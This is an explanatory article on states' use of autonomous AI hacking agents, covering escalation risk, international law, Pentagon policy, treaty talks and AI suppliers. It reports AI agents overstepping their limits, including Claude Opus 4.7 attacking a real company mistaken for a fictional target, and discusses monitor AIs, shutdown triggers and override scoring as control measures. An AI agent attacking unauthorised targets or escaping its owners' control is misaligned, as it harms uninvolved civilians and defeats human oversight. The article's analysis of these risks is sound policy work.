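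NotPetya spread partly by using EternalBlue, an exploit, or code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed it to break into Windows computers. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it. North Korean hackers used it the next month in WannaCry, ransomware that disrupted British hospitals, and NotPetya followed in June. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

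An owner can also lose control of a tool just by using it. In 2019 the security firm Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA tools a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group had probably reconstructed the tools from an attack it had observed.

An agent that works without contact with its operators has to carry its model and instructions, so a defender who captures a copy could obtain a working tool and perhaps learn what its owner wanted. A single exploit loses its value when people install a fix, but an agent that can find new flaws could stay useful for longer, at least until defenders had better agents of their own.

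Supporters can answer that everybody will soon have this ability anyway. If open-weight models match today's best models during 2027, as the NCSC expects, a leaked agent might bring the danger forward by only a few months. In the Institute's illustrative timeline, more states and possibly organised criminals could run highly autonomous agents one to three years after the first ones appear, and technically able individuals could do so after three to seven years.

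This answer is good for general hacking skill but weaker for what an intelligence agency adds, such as zero-days, training on classified operations, or knowledge of particular military equipment, because none of that comes with an open model. The software built around a model is also easier to steal than the model itself, because it is a much smaller file. If the United States lets vetted companies run operations, more organisations will have to guard this material. Criminals already widely use pirated copies of one commercial tool, Cobalt Strike, which is sold for testing a company's defences. The security firm Mandiant found Cobalt Strike in 28 percent of the intrusions it studied from 2021.

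### Escalation that nobody intended

Escalation is inadvertent when the side that caused it did not expect its actions to make the conflict more serious. The political scientist Ben Buchanan argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016) that intrusions risk this kind of escalation, because a state that discovers foreign software in its networks can't easily tell spying from preparation for an attack. The same access serves both purposes. An intelligence agency using AI agents could gain access to hundreds of networks in the time it now spends on a few. If the victim found many of these intrusions in the same week, it might reasonably think an attack was about to happen.

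The victim would also have less time to work out who is in its network and why. Investigators may need weeks to do this, while an agent could get from first access to a damaging effect in hours. Governments might then let automated defences respond to automated attacks for them.

Financial markets have already had an accident of this sort. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another so quickly that American share prices plunged within minutes. A five-second pause imposed by a futures exchange helped stop the fall, and prices recovered most of the loss in about half an hour. Rival militaries have no equivalent body that could pause both sides' automated operations.

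Such a loop would require a defender whose software counterattacks, perhaps by disabling the server from which an attack seems to come. That server may belong to a hospital in a third country. The defensive agents that the US Army is seeking would not create such a loop, since they would do things like block traffic and patch flaws on the Army's own network. But there is pressure to automate further. An Army official told DefenseScoop that the service has to respond at "machine speed", and 15 technology companies have helped the Pentagon to game out thousands of simultaneous autonomous attacks.

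The most serious case involves nuclear command systems, the satellites, sensors and communication networks that leaders use to detect a nuclear attack and order a response. Some of these also carry communications for conventional forces. An AI agent sent to disrupt an enemy's conventional forces could disable part of the nuclear network without the state that sent it knowing the two were connected. The enemy might mistake this for the start of an attack on its nuclear weapons and feel pressure to use them first. A Russian missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, and the American government would have to detect it, judge what it meant and decide how to respond within that time.

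The Institute's researchers think attacks on other targets are less likely to lead to a nuclear crisis. After an attack on banks or hospitals, governments would probably have time to talk, and a state that deliberately wrecks a power grid is probably already ready for conventional war. The researchers consider escalation through nuclear systems improbable too, but catastrophic if it happened. Senior American commanders have judged the cyber threat to their present nuclear systems "fairly minimal", partly because the equipment is old and poorly connected. Modernisation will make it more connected. Human hackers can also enter a nuclear system by accident, because states hide which servers matter. But a person who finds something unfamiliar can stop and ask an intelligence officer, which an agent under orders to stay silent cannot do.

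However, Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan found in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023) that cyber operations between states have rarely led to serious escalation. Operations usually take a long time to prepare and have limited effects, so they are poorly suited to quick, severe retaliation. Secrecy also lets a government ignore an intrusion without looking weak. No state treated NotPetya as grounds for war, despite the losses. Cyber operations can also take the place of more destructive attacks. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes, and Cyber Command attacked Iranian computer systems instead.

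Some of this restraint should survive automation. War would be as destructive as before, and political leaders could still refuse to start one. However, the Lonergans' explanation depends partly on operations being slow and weak, and automation is supposed to make them faster and stronger. The researchers writing in Just Security also credit human operators, who calibrated operations carefully and could pause, redirect or abort them. The record includes few known examples of the most dangerous case, an attack on a nuclear power's command systems during a crisis. It is good evidence that governments will tolerate a lot of hacking when people decide how to respond. This suggests that automating retaliation is considerably more dangerous than automating an intrusion.

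### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage can be a source of stability. In its account, a state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, would fear that the rival would use the system to dominate it or would lose control of the system. The state would therefore sabotage the project, starting with covert cyber operations and going as far as physical attacks on data centres if those failed. Since each side can foresee this, neither should try to race ahead alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and believe it roughly describes the situation already. They want states to make it safer by agreeing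 on how sabotage would escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed. Critics doubt that the comparison holds. A nuclear power can display its missiles and still use them, but a state that proves it has access to a rival's data centre will soon lose that access. The Institute's researchers argue that autonomous agents could carry out the sabotage but wouldn't make the threat of it much more believable. Past cyber operations have also rarely worked as coercion. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen found political concessions in only 4 percent of operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014, and the successful cases usually involved sanctions or military threats as well.

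It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A government would have to judge from outside how close a rival's project was to superintelligence, which even the project's owners might not know. If the government struck too early, it would have attacked an ordinary company, and if it waited too long, the sabotage might achieve nothing.

Defenders of the proposal can reply that deterrence doesn't require proof, because a government that merely suspects a rival has access to its data centres may be more careful. They can add that a threat to bomb the data centres requires no secret access. But a bombing threat is only as credible as a state's willingness to risk a war over a data centre. To maintain the cyber threat, each side would also want hidden access to the other's most valuable computers in peacetime, and whoever discovered an intruder there would have to guess whether the sabotage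 had begun.

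## Which rules apply, and what limits are proposed

Most governments accept that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, covers cyber operations in a war. But its strictest rules apply only to "attacks", and governments disagree about which cyber operations are attacks.

### When a cyber operation is an attack

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding guide by a group of international lawyers, counts a cyber operation as an attack if it is reasonably expected to injure people or damage objects. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) notes that the lawyers could not agree about operations that disable something without physically damaging it. Israel counts only physical damage, while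 France also counts a loss of function. Wiping the computers that schedule an army's fuel deliveries could therefore be an attack under the French view but not under the Israeli one.

Anyone planning an attack must aim only at military objectives (distinction). They must not go ahead if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage (proportionality). They must also take precautions, such as checking the target, choosing the least harmful feasible method and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. In operations that fall short of an attack, they must still take care to spare civilians.

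States that have joined the protocol must also review each new weapon to check whether the law would prohibit its use. The United States has not joined, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. According to Nayak and colleagues, no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon.

### A server shared with a hospital

Suppose a commander orders an AI agent to disable an enemy's air-defence network for six hours while aircraft cross the border. The agent gets in and finds that the program that combines radar data runs on the same server as a hospital's medication records. It could shut down the whole server at once, spend another hour trying to stop only the radar program, or withdraw.

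The server's military use makes it a possible target, but hospitals have special protection and any harm to patients counts against the attack. If the agent can stop only the radar program and achieve much the same military result, shutting down the whole server would be unlawful. If it can't, whether the shutdown is lawful depends on how badly patients would suffer and how much the raid matters.

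| Judgement | What the commander can settle before launch | What remains for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Is the target military? | The air-defence network is | Whether this server belongs to it, and what else runs there |
| What is the effect worth? | The value of six hours without radar | Nothing, though it may not hear that the raid is off |
| How much civilian harm is acceptable? | None to medical systems, and a limit for others | An estimate of who depends on the server |
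| Which method? | The narrowest one first | Whether the narrow method would work here |
| When to stop? | On finding any medical system | Recognising one, perhaps from file names in a foreign language |

The commander can make most of the value judgements in advance, which leaves the agent mainly with questions of fact. Agents have got such questions badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, attacked a real company because its name matched the fictional target's. A rule to withdraw on finding any medical system is the safest choice, but an enemy who learned of it could probably make the agent withdraw by putting hospital files on every military server, though this would be unlawful.

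The wording of the order matters too. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Tan, 2026) is about civilian hackers, but it identifies a property that applies equally to soldiers, which is how much of the decision-making a person fixes at launch. Someone who lays a mine has already decided what will set it off. Someone who tells an agent to "disable the air-defence network" has decided much less than someone who lists two programs on three servers and forbids everything else. The paper found that existing technical instruments for governing AI do not record this property. A military could record it for every operation, which would help investigators after an error.

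### Whether an autonomous attack can be lawful

Those who think such automation can be lawful argue that the law has never required a person to approve every action. A commander may fire a missile that nobody can recall, if there is good reason to expect a lawful result. An agent with a short target list, a time limit and well-tested effects could meet the same standard. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, similarly said in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* that existing military rules cover the risk to civilians, since "we know going in about hospitals, schools and so on". He added that the command would never deploy a tool with no human in the loop, which is hard to reconcile with the Army's plan for agents on air-gapped networks.

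Opponents reply that the law addresses people, who must weigh civilian harm against military advantage in circumstances they understand. A commander cannot do this for a network nobody has mapped. The law also forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who want limits rather than a ban, suggest that some autonomous cyber operations could be inherently indiscriminate if the risk of losing control is high enough.

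Nayak and colleagues try to measure human control. They score a system from 0 to 1 on how well its owners understand it (U), can predict it (P) and can override it (O), whether they have time to step in (T), and whether they can audit it afterwards (A). The total is 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A. With the settings they chose, the total must be at least 0.7π + 0.28, where π is the probability that the most doubtful target is civilian. Stuxnet scores 0.44. A hypothetical well-governed system scores 0.91, which is enough only if π is 0.9 or less.

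The researchers call the weights illustrative. Their finding that no system passes against wholly civilian targets is also weak evidence about autonomy, because attacking such targets is unlawful however good the controls are. Their separate override test is more informative. It requires a score of about 0.93, and an agent that nobody can call off scores zero, so that agent fails whatever its target. But the missile would fail too, so this test is stricter than present law.

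The hospital example favours the first view for short operations on networks that analysts already know well. It offers much less support for sending an agent to explore an unfamiliar network and choose what to break, the task for which an agent's ability to adapt would be most useful.

### Who answers for an error

If a military unit's AI agent unlawfully damages the hospital, the state is responsible. International law treats the conduct of a state's organs as its own, and Nayak and colleagues argue that automation does not change this. A state is also responsible for contractors and other private parties that act under its direction or control, but the International Court of Justice set a demanding test for this in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment. Financing and equipping a group, and even selecting its targets, was not enough. The United States might therefore not be responsible for the actions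 of the vetted companies it wants to use against criminal groups, unless the law gives them governmental powers.

Holding an individual responsible is harder. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and the commander in the example only wanted to stop a radar. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a similar problem with a drone swarm that keeps searching after the tanks it was sent to hit have scattered. It is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for what the swarm hit next. The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which the state would owe compensation even if nobody had committed a crime.

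Nayak and colleagues propose treaty language that would also hold the state responsible, but would excuse a state whose system had passed their test and then acted outside its programmed limits. That exception could weaken existing law, under which a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their orders, and it would excuse some cases where an owner loses control.

### Hacking outside armed conflict

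Most state hacking happens outside armed conflict, so humanitarian law does not apply to it. The principle of non-intervention forbids states from coercing one another in matters each may decide for itself, such as its elections. Governments disagree about whether sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. France holds that an intrusion into its systems can violate its sovereignty, while the United Kingdom does not accept that such a rule exists.

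International law does not generally forbid spying as such, although the victim country's law usually does. An AI agent that only copies files from a power company may therefore break no international rule. If it crashes the company's control system while looking for those files, many more governments would call the operation unlawful.

### The Pentagon's exemption for cyber

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Designers must build the weapon so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, but the directive does not require a human in the loop. Designers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must finish its task within the time and area its operators intended, or else stop or ask for further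 instructions. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

None of this applies to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The first version of the directive, issued in November 2012, had a similar exclusion. Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* attributed this to the military's wish to respond to threats in real time and its shortage of specialists. The Pentagon was then seeking ideas for a system called Plan X, which would let planners mark actions that software could carry out without monitoring. The system might also keep working if it lost contact. The Army's ECHOTRIBBLE plan for worm-like agents therefore has a precedent more than a decade old.

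Supporters of the exclusion can add that cyber operations have their own approval process, and that the law of war applies with or without the directive. But approving an operation doesn't test the tool, and the directive would require testing before there was any operation to approve. Nextgov worried in 2012 that mistakes could go unchecked. The agents that broke into real companies in 2026 strengthen this concern, since their owners found some of the break-ins only by searching old records.

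Removing the exclusion might also achieve less than it seems, because the directive waives senior approval for some autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Many hacking agents could arguably qualify, though they would still have to pass the tests.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, or by about 3 September. No new version had been made public by early December, so whether the Pentagon issued one is unconfirmed, and the 2023 exclusion is the last known position. The memorandum does not mention the exclusion. It calls for faster adoption of AI, which favours keeping the exclusion, but also for systems that people can steer and control, which favours dropping it.

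Critics have paid little attention to the exclusion either. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, but he did not ask about cyber operations. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation that would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require manual control in an emergency, records of how a system selects targets, and a repository of failures and near misses. If Congress copies the directive's scope along with its process, the law will not cover hacking agents. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

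### Limits that states could agree on

States have debated lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the group's text.

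The talks broke down on 21 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, most states at the review conference wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, but all 128 parties had to agree. The parties settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also reports that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate for a binding ban.

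Adding cyber capabilities to these talks would be difficult even with a better mandate, because the talks concern lethal weapons and an AI agent that switches off a radar kills nobody directly. A wider scope would also give reluctant governments another reason to object.

The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024, deals with commercial hacking tools such as spyware. More than twenty states backed its voluntary code of practice in 2025. They pledged to regulate the market, buy from responsible suppliers and oversee their own use of such tools. The code could affect AI agents that a government buys, but it has little bearing on ones a military builds itself.

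The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy expects states to reject an outright ban, as they have for autonomous weapons, and proposes narrower limits. A president or minister would authorise high-risk operations after reading a risk assessment, and legislative committees would receive classified briefings. A human would watch any agent sent to destroy physical systems and could override it at once. For agents out of contact, the Institute suggests a second AI system that monitors the first and shuts it down if it behaves strangely. It also suggests a hidden shutdown trigger that only the owner could use, to keep an enemy from shutting the agent down. Nobody has shown that either device works reliably in a hostile network, and the shutdown signal would still have to reach the agent.

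The Institute also wants states to pledge not to use autonomous agents against nuclear command systems, hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure. This goes beyond humanitarian law, which sometimes permits attacks on a power grid that supplies an army. The pledge on nuclear command systems has the clearest benefit for every nuclear power, although an agent could still break it by accident.

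| Proposed limit | Whom it would bind | How anyone could check |
|---|---|---|
| UN instrument that includes cyber | States that join, if it is binding | States' own reports, with little chance of inspection |
| Ending the directive's cyber exclusion | The US military | Test results and internal reviews, which Congress could demand |
| Pall Mall code | States that back it, voluntarily | Export licences and purchasing records |
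| Senior authorisation | Any government that adopts it | Signed approvals, open to legislative committees |
| Fail-safes | Agencies that build or deploy agents | Tests before use, and agents recovered afterwards |
| Pledge to spare nuclear command systems | States that make it | Intrusions that the victim detects and can attribute |

The usual objection to a ban is that nobody could verify it. A state can hide an agent on an ordinary server, and much of the work looks like defensive research. Inspectors would need access to secret software, and showing it to them would help a rival defend against it. Even a victim who caught an intruder might be unable to prove that software, rather than a person, had chosen each step.

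Supporters of limits reply that a rule can be useful without inspectors. Ministers can enforce authorisation rules within their own government, and an agent that carries its instructions may leave evidence behind. This argument is stronger for rules about targets, which are easier to check than rules about autonomy. A victim can tell that somebody disabled a hospital whether or not an agent did it. A ban on building agents would be the hardest to check, because a violation might leave no trace outside the state that committed it.

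### AI companies as suppliers

Companies can set their own limits in their terms of sale. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons. Neither was specifically about hacking. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

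The dispute complicated the government's use of Anthropic's latest models but did not end it everywhere. Axios reported that the National Security Agency, which protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, had access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had held that model back from general release because of its hacking ability.

AI companies' terms only partly settle whether states may use their models for offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's general policy forbids breaking into systems without permission. Its 2024 exceptions for selected government agencies allowed foreign intelligence analysis but kept the ban on "malicious cyber operations". It is debatable whether a lawful military operation is malicious. OpenAI's general rules also prohibit malicious hacking, but the Pentagon contract terms it published in February 2026 allowed all lawful uses, with limits on directing autonomous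 weapons where law or department policy requires human control. That limit may not cover a hacking agent, because Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber. In 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. It has since signed a deal for classified use of its Gemini models, according to a report cited by Axios.

Those who favour selling AI models to states for this use argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to defend a country. A company's refusal to sell may also have little effect. Novotny said that Cyber Command was building infrastructure to switch between suppliers, and that it could accommodate even an open-source Chinese model if operators wanted one. A careful company that stays involved can at least test its model for the job and warn the customer about the model's weaknesses.

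The case against selling models to states is strongest for agents that act without supervision. Anthropic attributed its models' attacks on real companies to recklessness, and a supplier may see little of what its model does on a classified network. If the alternatives are worse, refusing to sell can also delay a state's programme, even if it does not stop the programme.

Trump's memorandum would reduce a supplier's influence after the sale. It requires that no company be able to disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval, and it directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The government has good reason for this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a system that soldiers depend on in a war. But a company that discovered its model was ignoring target limits could not withdraw or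 repair it without persuading the government to act.
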